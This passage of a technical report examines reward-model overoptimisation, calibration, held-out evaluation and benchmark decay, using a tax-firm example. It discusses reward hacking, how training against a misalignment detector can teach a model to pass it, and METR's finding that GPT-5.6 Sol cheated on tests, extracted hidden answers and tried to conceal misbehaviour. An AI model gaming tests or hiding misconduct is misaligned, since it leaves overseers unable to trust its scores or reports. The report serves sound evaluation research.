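labels for a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real shift of Δ 80% of the time. With σ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 283 labels. At ten minutes per answer, the adviser would need about 47 hours.

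If the firm runs five such audits, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 23%. Testing each audit at the 1% level brings that chance back to about 5% but requires more labels.

| Smallest shift to detect | Labels for one audit | Labels for each of five audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71 | 106 |
| 0.05 | 283 | 421 |
| 0.02 | 1,766 | 2,628 |

These figures hold for an exact map, so a map fitted to few labels needs a larger audit. The firm can use the same labels twice, as long as it tests the old map on them before fitting the next one.

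### New labels in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the effect of collecting new labels between rounds of training. In each of four rounds, the current policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human labellers, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and optimised the policy against it with a very weak KL penalty.

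After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end.

The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from all rounds together. By the fourth round this meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the advantage probably came from having more data. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 also did much better than the one from the first round, which suggests that the source of the labels matters as well as their number. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the labels, although combinations of larger reward models came close by the fourth round.

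The most reliable approach was to start each round of training from the original policy and train it against the improved reward model. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, even with a better reward model. The tax firm should therefore keep its original assistant to retrain from, because new labels can correct the score without fixing an assistant that has already learned to exploit it.

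### Reweighting the old labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get more out of the old ones. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. For a pair of answers a and b, the weight is

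w = [π′(a) · π′(b)] / [π_ref(a) · π_ref(b)]

where π′ is the current policy.

Reweighting helps because a reward model is usually too simple to be accurate for all answers. Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and falls after that, but the reward model can represent only a straight line. A line fitted to the old assistant's mostly short answers slopes upwards. If training makes the answers longer, giving more weight to the few long answers in the old data makes the line slope downwards, which is correct for the new assistant.

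The method can't help with kinds of answers that are missing from the old data, and large weights make the estimate noisy. The method's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight is ten times as large, the same bound requires a hundred times as much data. Landesberg and Narayan's attempt to reweight old answers failed for similar reasons.

In their main experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. When judged by a larger reward model, its summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time with the new method.

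The method also changes the shaping by measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy, instead of the original one, after each retraining. A further experiment, with a single run of each version, separates the effects of the two changes.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| KL penalty measured from the latest policy, old reward model | 67.5% |
| Same penalty, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
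| Same penalty, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points are weak evidence for reweighting, since win rates in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points between runs. The weights also barely differed, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to control the noise. A pair that the new policy is a million times less likely to write still has a weight of 0.986. The comparison doesn't include retraining the reward model with equal weights, which might have done just as well.

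Moving the reference point works better in practice than lowering β, although the two are equivalent in theory. If the first stage produces π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(S/β) and the second uses π₁ as its reference, the result is π₂ ∝ π_ref · exp(2S/β), the same as a single stage with half the penalty. But Ackermann and colleagues couldn't match their method by lowering β in ordinary training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise found that training in stages led to about the same reward-model score as a single stage with a weaker penalty, but to a significantly higher true reward. The closed-form optimum can't explain this difference, so it must come from the path that training takes.

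Ackermann and colleagues continued training from the latest policy, an approach that had worked badly for Wolf and colleagues. The most likely reason for the different results is that Ackermann's policies had not yet collapsed when the team switched reward models. Ackermann's KL penalty was 500 times as large as Wolf's, although the two studies may have used different reward scales.

### Correcting a pass/fail verifier

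When a program checks the answers, as in mathematics, the reward is often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct such a verifier during training. If it passes a share ρ₀ of wrong answers and fails a share ρ₁ of right ones, they replace its verdict R with

R̂ = (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

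This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to one answer at a time. The tax firm's judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, so ρ₀ is 0.30 and ρ₁ is 0.05, and a pass counts as 1.08 and a fail as −0.46. The reward is unbiased because a good answer receives 1 on average and a bad one 0.

The correction is unbiased only if the error rates are the same for every answer. Suppose one in seven bad answers cites an invented ruling. The judge passes 90% of these and 20% of other bad answers, so the overall rate, ρ₀, is 0.30. After the correction, an answer with an invented ruling receives an average reward of 0.92, close to the 1 for a good answer, so training will make invented rulings more common. Once they appear in four in seven bad answers, ρ₀ has doubled to 0.60. The firm can estimate the new rate and update the correction, but an answer with an invented ruling still receives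 0.86 on average. To remove the incentive, the firm needs a separate error rate for answers that cite rulings.

If the error rates are constant, the correction hardly matters. R̂ is a straight-line function of R, so, as with any straight-line calibration, using it has the same effect as changing β. GRPO, the training method that Cai and colleagues used, removes even that effect. It draws a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same result with or without the correction. The researchers noticed this and passed the corrected values to the algorithm directly.

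They also propose a second correction, which needs only ρ₁. It counts a pass as ρ₁ and a fail as ρ₁ − 1, which subtracts a constant from the verdict. This doesn't change the average direction of training either, though it can make training more or less stable.

The experiments on real verifiers used the second correction. A rule-based program checked the answers to maths problems, and a small language model rechecked a random sample of those it rejected. If the program accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the model overturns 5 of the 40 rejections it rechecks, the program has wrongly rejected about 50 answers, so ρ₁ is about 50/650, or 8%. Repeating this throughout training keeps the estimate up to date as the policy changes. Across four language models, training with the corrected reward raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points compared with training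 on the program's uncorrected verdicts.

The correction bypasses GRPO's usual rescaling, so some or all of this gain may come from the change of scale. The estimate also accounts only for correct answers that the program rejects. It assumes every accepted answer is correct, so it would not detect a policy that learns to get wrong answers accepted, which is the more dangerous change.

Cai and colleagues tested their corrections with error rates that varied by format. The simulated verifier rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Average accuracy was 17.6% after training with uncorrected rewards, below the untrained model's 20.3%, and 31% to 32% with the corrections. But the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so a right answer was always more likely to pass than a wrong one, and the test included no case like the invented rulings.

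### Ranking answers against the reference policy

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) uses "calibration" in a different sense. Its calibrated reward for an answer is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same question that score lower, with ties counting half. This calibration step uses no oracle labels, so it is a kind of shaping by the definitions above.

The algorithm first draws 100 answers to each training question from the reference policy and scores them with the reward model. During training, it compares each new answer's score with these 100 scores to estimate the answer's rank u, between 0 and 1. It then trains on a transform of that rank, Φ(u), with an ordinary KL penalty. With 100 draws, all the estimated ranks for a question are within 0.14 of their true values with 95% confidence.

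Ranks put every question on the same scale. If the judge's marks vary widely on some questions and only slightly on others, training on raw marks concentrates on the questions where they vary widely, whereas training on ranks treats both kinds alike.

The transform depends on how the firm will use the trained assistant. If customers see one draft, Φ(u) = u is the best choice for winning comparisons with the old assistant. With Φ(u) = log u, the optimal policy gives an answer of rank u a weight proportional to u^(1/β), which is the same as best-of-n with n = 1 + 1/β. If the firm plans to draft four answers and show the best, the top of the range matters most, and Balashankar and colleagues found that Φ(u) = e¹⁰ᵘ works well. Moving from rank 0.9 to 1.0 then adds 55 times as much reward as moving from 0.5 to 0.6. For safety, they use a transform that is steepest at the bottom of the range, because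 an attacker may try a harmful request many times and keep the worst answer.

In tests with PaLM 2, an older Google language model, this raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries compared with the best alternative. The win rate against an attacker who keeps the worst of several answers rose by up to 5%. A larger PaLM 2 model, which agrees with human preferences about 77% of the time, judged the answers. The extra scoring took about 29% of the total training time. That share is low because the researchers trained for the equivalent of 80 passes through the data; by the same arithmetic, it would be 77% with 10 passes.

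Ranking preserves the order of the answers to each question, so it can't correct a judge that prefers the wrong answer, and it can make the consequences worse. In Gans's three-answer example, the raw reward for the worst answer, C, is 0.02 higher than for the best, A, and A's is 0.14 higher than B's. After ranking, C scores 0.99, A 0.735 and B 0.245, so C's lead over A grows from a seventh of A's lead over B to about half. The highest quality that KL-penalised training can reach falls from 0.862 to 0.822. With the transform e¹⁰ᵘ, quality falls from the first step. Calibrating the reward to the outcome before ranking the scores avoids this, because it puts C last.

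Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibrated reward models were less easily misled by a phrase that the researchers had planted in the preferred training answers. A change in ranking can hardly explain this, because calibration doesn't change which of two answers to the same question scores higher.

### Correlation as a warning signal

A developer who has true outcomes for the training answers can check whether the score still follows them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. They also recorded whether each answer was correct, without using this in training, and calculated the correlation between the reward and correctness over a moving window of 128 answers.

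The reward rose steadily while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. The model mostly stopped giving an answer, and the share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no dropped from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk limited responses to 256 tokens and asked for the answer at the end, so longer responses may have been cut off before reaching it.

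The near-zero correlation was a correct warning, but it was present from the start. The model began at chance accuracy and its reward had nothing to do with correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that the correlation can detect a good score going bad. The researchers calculated it only after the run, with one model and one random seed. A correlation over 128 answers has a standard error of about 0.09, so it would also be slow to show a moderate decline.

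Another drawback is that this approach needs the true outcome for all of the roughly 15,000 training answers. A firm with that many labels could train on them directly. Checking accuracy now and then would have revealed the problem sooner. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476.

During its regular audits, the tax firm could calculate the correlation within questions, which is the one that matters for optimisation. If the true correlation is 0.27, as in Landesberg's main test, about 120 labels (eight answers to each of 15 questions) would give the firm an 80% chance of detecting that it is above zero.

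### Comparing the two repairs with their combination

A direct test would train the same model with calibration alone, shaping alone, both and neither. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) comes close. It compares an ordinary reward with one calibrated against the reference model, both with a KL penalty of β = 0.001, and also tests the calibrated reward without the penalty. When both used the penalty, the model trained on the calibrated reward had a 78.1% win rate against the one trained on the ordinary reward, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and ties counted as half. The calibrated reward reduced reward hacking even without the penalty.

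However, this calibration uses the reference model instead of outcome labels, and no version omits both repairs. The penalty is also so weak that removing it may change little. None of the experiments in this section compares all four versions using a score calibrated to outcome labels. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, a developer would need about 566 labels per version to detect a difference of 0.05 in average quality between two versions. All four versions would need about 2,260, in addition to the labels used for calibration.

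## Which scores should be trained on, and which kept for evaluation?

The tax firm needs to keep at least one of its measures out of training. If it trained its assistant on all of them (the judge's marks, the adviser's labels and perhaps a program that looks up cited rulings), it would have no independent check on whether the advice had improved along with the scores. Even a measure kept out of training comes under some optimisation pressure, because people use evaluation scores to make choices.

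### Choosing by score is also optimisation

Developers save many versions of a model during training, try several prompts with each, and release the combination that scores best. This is best-of-n applied to whole versions instead of single answers.

Suppose the firm has 20 versions of the assistant, all of which answer 70% of questions correctly, and the adviser marks a separate random sample of 300 answers from each. The standard error of each result is 2.6 percentage points, and the best of 20 results is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to be right about 75% of the time. Choosing it does no harm, because the versions are equally good, but the firm would report five points of improvement that don't exist. Marking 300 new answers from the winner would remove this bias.

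This kind of error comes from chance, so new labels from the adviser remove it. If the firm chooses by the judge's marks instead, it also favours versions that exploit the judge's biases, and it can't detect that by collecting more marks from the same judge.

### How a held-out test wears out

The problem gets worse when developers use earlier results to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this effect in machine learning competitions, where participants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score.

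A participant can climb an ordinary leaderboard without learning anything about the problem. For a yes-or-no task, the participant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 submissions, the combination scores about 57% on the leaderboard, by a normal approximation calculated for this report, but its accuracy on new data is 50%. This gap grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels.

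Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a participant can see only about 20 improvements, however many submissions they make. This limits how many different sequences of feedback are possible, and therefore how many different submissions the feedback could lead to. Blum and Hardt add up the probability of a large error over all of these. With a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is, with high probability, at most on the order of

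(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The constants are large, though. The table, calculated for this report from their formulas, gives the number of labels that guarantees an error of at most 0.10 with 95% probability.

| | 100 submissions | 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions fixed before anyone sees a score | 415 | 645 |
| Ladder, with submissions that depend on earlier scores | 34,000 | 51,000 |

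The firm can't afford 34,000 labels, but the guarantee covers the worst case, and real developers are rarely that adversarial. When Blum and Hardt reran a real photo-rating competition with 1,785 submissions and 3,600 public labels, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had shown little overfitting. They suggest that people already follow the Ladder's rule if they use a test only to check whether a new version clearly beats their best one.

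The protection weakens if participants pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five teams in one firm that share their results would count as one participant with five accounts.

For written answers, the firm reuses questions more than labels, because the adviser has to mark each new version's answers. If developers keep adjusting the assistant until it does well on the same 300 questions, even accurate marks can overstate how well it answers other questions. The firm can avoid this by drawing new questions from those customers send in.

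### Training against a detector, or only testing with it

Whether to train on a measure or keep it for evaluation matters most when the measure is meant to detect something a developer wants to rule out. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a test for *misalignment*, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In its example, 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

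A developer could train models until one passes a held-out evaluation, discarding those that fail. If 10 of every 100 runs produce aligned models, of which 9 pass, and the other 90 produce misaligned models, of which 9 also pass, then a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Discarding the failures doesn't change the share of aligned models among those that pass, just as a correct calibration map stays correct under best-of-n selection.

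The post argues that if the developer instead penalises failure during training, the chance probably stays near 10%, because the penalty can turn a misaligned model that fails into one that passes. The 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions, but the post acknowledges that the 10% is a guess about how training behaves.

A commenter on the post objected that training runs don't succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, most of a developer's ideas may fail together. The table, calculated for this report, compares independent runs with fully correlated ones, where there is a 10% chance that all runs produce aligned models and a 90% chance that none do.

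| Failures before the first pass | Chance of alignment, independent runs | Chance of alignment, all runs alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

The true figure probably lies between the two columns, so anyone relying on a pass needs to know how many runs failed before it.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, makes a broader objection. By Bayes' rule,

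odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned)/P(pass | misaligned)

and training on the test can change both factors. In the example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9, the ratio is 9, and the result is even odds. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, so that the ratio falls to 1, but also raises the share of aligned models to 60%. The developer is then better off having trained on it. If the share rises only to 30%, keeping the test for evaluation is better.

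The choice also depends on how many runs a developer can afford. In the example, a developer needs 5.6 runs on average to get one that passes, and there is a 55% chance that the first three all fail. Someone who can afford only one run gains more from improving that run than from testing it reliably. According to the reply, a developer who can afford several should use the test to find out which training methods work, not only to discard failures.

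The reply usefully distinguishes approximations of the goal from exact requirements that cover only part of it, although these arguments don't settle in general which measures to train on. The tax firm's citation checker tests an exact requirement, because an answer that cites a nonexistent ruling is always bad. Training on the checker is therefore fairly safe. The judge's marks are an approximation, so if the firm trains on them, it needs the adviser's labels as a separate check.

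METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, applied similar reasoning in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It credited OpenAI for not training against the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR found cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that these were visible. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

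### Whether gains reach the measures left out

If training on one measure also improves measures kept out of training, the gain is more likely to be real. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using six measures of *faithfulness*, which is how well a chain of thought reflects the way the model reached its answer.

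Four of the measures change the reasoning and check the effect on the answer. They cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, replace the text with meaningless symbols, or paraphrase its first part. A model that relied on its reasoning should become less sure of its answer after any of the first three changes, but not after a paraphrase. The fifth measure compares the words of the question that influenced the reasoning with those that influenced the answer. The sixth makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

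For each multiple-choice question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and scored them on one measure. They then trained the model to produce chains like the highest-scoring one. In half of the experiments, they did this by contrasting that chain with the lowest-scoring one. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

Among the four measures that alter the reasoning, training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases. The clearest conflict was that training on the inserted-mistakes score worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the first rewards a model for reacting to changes and the second rewards it for ignoring them. The result could be due to chance, since a score equally likely to rise or fall would fall in at least 8 of 12 cases about 19% of the time.

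Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning measure as the more reliable training target, though it has hardly any advantage in how often training on one measure improved another. Training on it improved the other measures in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training on one of the four improved the unlearning measure in 40 of 48 (83%). The gains in the unlearning measure ranged from about a fifth to about four fifths of what training on it directly achieved.

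Nobody knows how the models reached their answers, so none of the six measures can serve as the outcome. When two measures disagree after training, the developer learns that at least one is incomplete but not which one. The tax firm is in a better position because it can ask the adviser.

Another approach is to test whether a score responds to the right things. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) changes features that shouldn't matter, such as formatting, while checking that the meaning stays the same. It then compares how much of a score's improvement comes from these features and how much from content. The firm could turn an answer's bullet points into prose and see whether its mark drops, then make a tax rate wrong and see whether the mark drops further.

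On 1,200 language-model outputs labelled by people, the method found 78.6% of the real cases of gaming, and 74.2% of the cases it flagged were real. Its usefulness depends on how common gaming is. If half of the labelled outputs were gamed, these figures imply that the method also flags 27% of honest answers. In a stream where only 5% of answers are gamed, about 13% of its flags would then be correct. The adviser could still use the flags to decide which answers to check first.

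The results for simulated games and robots look slightly better, at 78.4% and 81.7%, but they are weak evidence that altering irrelevant features would work as well without the true reward. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two figures for a set of six detectors, at least two of which compare the score with the true reward.

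Akter and colleagues also used their method to correct training as it ran, which raised the rate at which people preferred the model's answers by 8.3 points. This makes the stress test part of the training signal, so a developer who does it needs a separate check on the result, such as the human ratings used here.

### Correcting a benchmark for length

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in 2023 and 2024, used a judge model to compare a system's answers with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise a system's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected the win rate without changing the task. It fitted a logistic regression to predict the judge's preference from the instruction, the system and the difference in length, then estimated the win rate with the effect of length removed.

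According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction resembles calibration, but its regression predicts the judge's preferences, and the human votes are used only to check the result.

Later that year, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction, achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. A null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with automated judges. The correlation of 0.98 was based on responses meant to answer the questions. The length correction could reduce the judge's length bias, but it did not protect against responses designed to exploit the judge in other ways.

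Developers have since turned to other kinds of test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one in which a program checks a model's solutions to coding problems, and another, GDPval, in which professionals write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. Flattery is less likely to raise a score given by a program than one given by a judge model, but the program's tests can also be wrong, and a model may find a way to pass them without doing the task.

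### Three results from one evaluation

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

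The result depends on how METR counts those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves without cheating, but the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model can pass by any means. Excluding cheating attempts would be fair if cheating were equally common on all tasks, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

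The suite also has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR published all three numbers but said that none was a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. No counting rule can show what the model would have done without cheating. To find that out, METR would have to change the test, for example by closing the loopholes and adding longer tasks. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

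### Withdrawing a test

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix problems in real open-source software, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI tried to repair the original SWE-bench by creating this version. It had engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 that seemed fair.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of these 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). Most of the faulty problems had tests that required either a particular implementation or functions that the description never mentioned. In one case, a fix failed unless it contained a function with a specific name, which the model had no way to infer.

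These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 percentage points for measuring further progress.

OpenAI found a second fault, which dropping the faulty problems wouldn't fix. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. A developer can't correct the scores for this advantage without knowing how much each model remembers and how much that helped. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

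OpenAI retracted that recommendation five months later, in July 2026. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the tasks as suspect. A closer review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

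Some tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete work. By the agents' count, this was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and another 23.3% had other faults. If that 23.3% were impossible, no model could honestly score above 77%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Some models may have guessed what the tests required, but others copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

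OpenAI's closer review covered only the tasks its filter had flagged. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. The two estimates use different definitions, but both imply far too many faults for a benchmark on which leading models differ by a few points.

### Testing a proxy on past experiments

Audits of single tasks don't show whether a proxy leads to good decisions. A firm that has made many changes can check this directly. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, did so for a large recommendation system at Google. The outcome they wanted to improve was the number of daily active users, which changes slowly and varies so much by chance that most experiments can't detect an effect on it.

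One study used more than 300 past experiments, each comparing a modified system with the existing one. For each experiment, the researchers recorded the short-term effect on several candidate measures and the effect on the outcome, daily active users in the final week of a month. They then searched for weighted averages of the candidates that were sensitive, meaning they often showed a statistically significant effect, and whose effects correlated strongly with those on the outcome. These criteria conflicted because the most sensitive measures were the least related to the outcome.

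They then tested the chosen proxy on more than 500 later experiments. It detected effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term number of users did. When the long-term effect on users was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term number. It never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction in these experiments, though in other analyses it did so in under 1% of cases.

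Each data point is a change that somebody made, so this tests whether changes that improve the proxy also improve the outcome, which a correlation across users or answers can't do. The test covers only the usual kinds of change, and it can't confirm that the proxy moved in the right direction when the effect on the outcome was too small to detect. Zito and colleagues therefore also keep a group of users who receive none of the changes chosen with the proxy, to measure the combined long-term effect of those changes. They refit the proxy every five to six months.

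They also split their measures between training and evaluation. Some measures correlated with the outcome but were too narrow for the final proxy, so the team used them to train the recommendation system instead. According to Zito and colleagues, this led to several changes that improved users' long-term experience.

The tax firm could start such a record by noting how much the judge's average mark and the adviser's average mark moved with each change to the assistant. The record would take time to become informative, because even if the two marks moved in the same direction in all of the first 20 changes, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

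### What an evaluation report should state

A reader can't tell from a score of 72 how the tax firm obtained it. The table, which uses invented figures, lists the details the firm should publish with the score.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of calibration | Adviser's marks from 1 to 12 September |
| Policies covered | Versions 3 and 4; version 5 is new |
| Use in training | Judge's marks used in training; adviser's marks not |
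| Choices made with the test | Best of 20 versions, all tested on the same questions |
| Disallowed answers | Invented rulings count as failures; 4% of answers |
| New labels | 300 random answers from version 5; average residual −0.01 (95% interval −0.04 to +0.02) |

The last row matters most because only it measures the released version directly. The firm can produce it with the audit it already runs after each round of training. The other rows help a reader judge how far to trust the score between audits. An outside evaluator should also state who could change or block the report. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, explaining that OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

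Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* proposes that benchmarks should expire unless someone independent confirms that they still measure what they were meant to. Its warning signs include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, and gains that don't appear in real use. Its claim that every metric decays under enough pressure is too strong as a guide to timing, since 1,785 submissions did little damage to the photo competition's leaderboard. An expiry rule based on use would fit the evidence better than a fixed date. The firm could treat its calibration as expired whenever it changes the judge or the training objective, or after a set number of releases.
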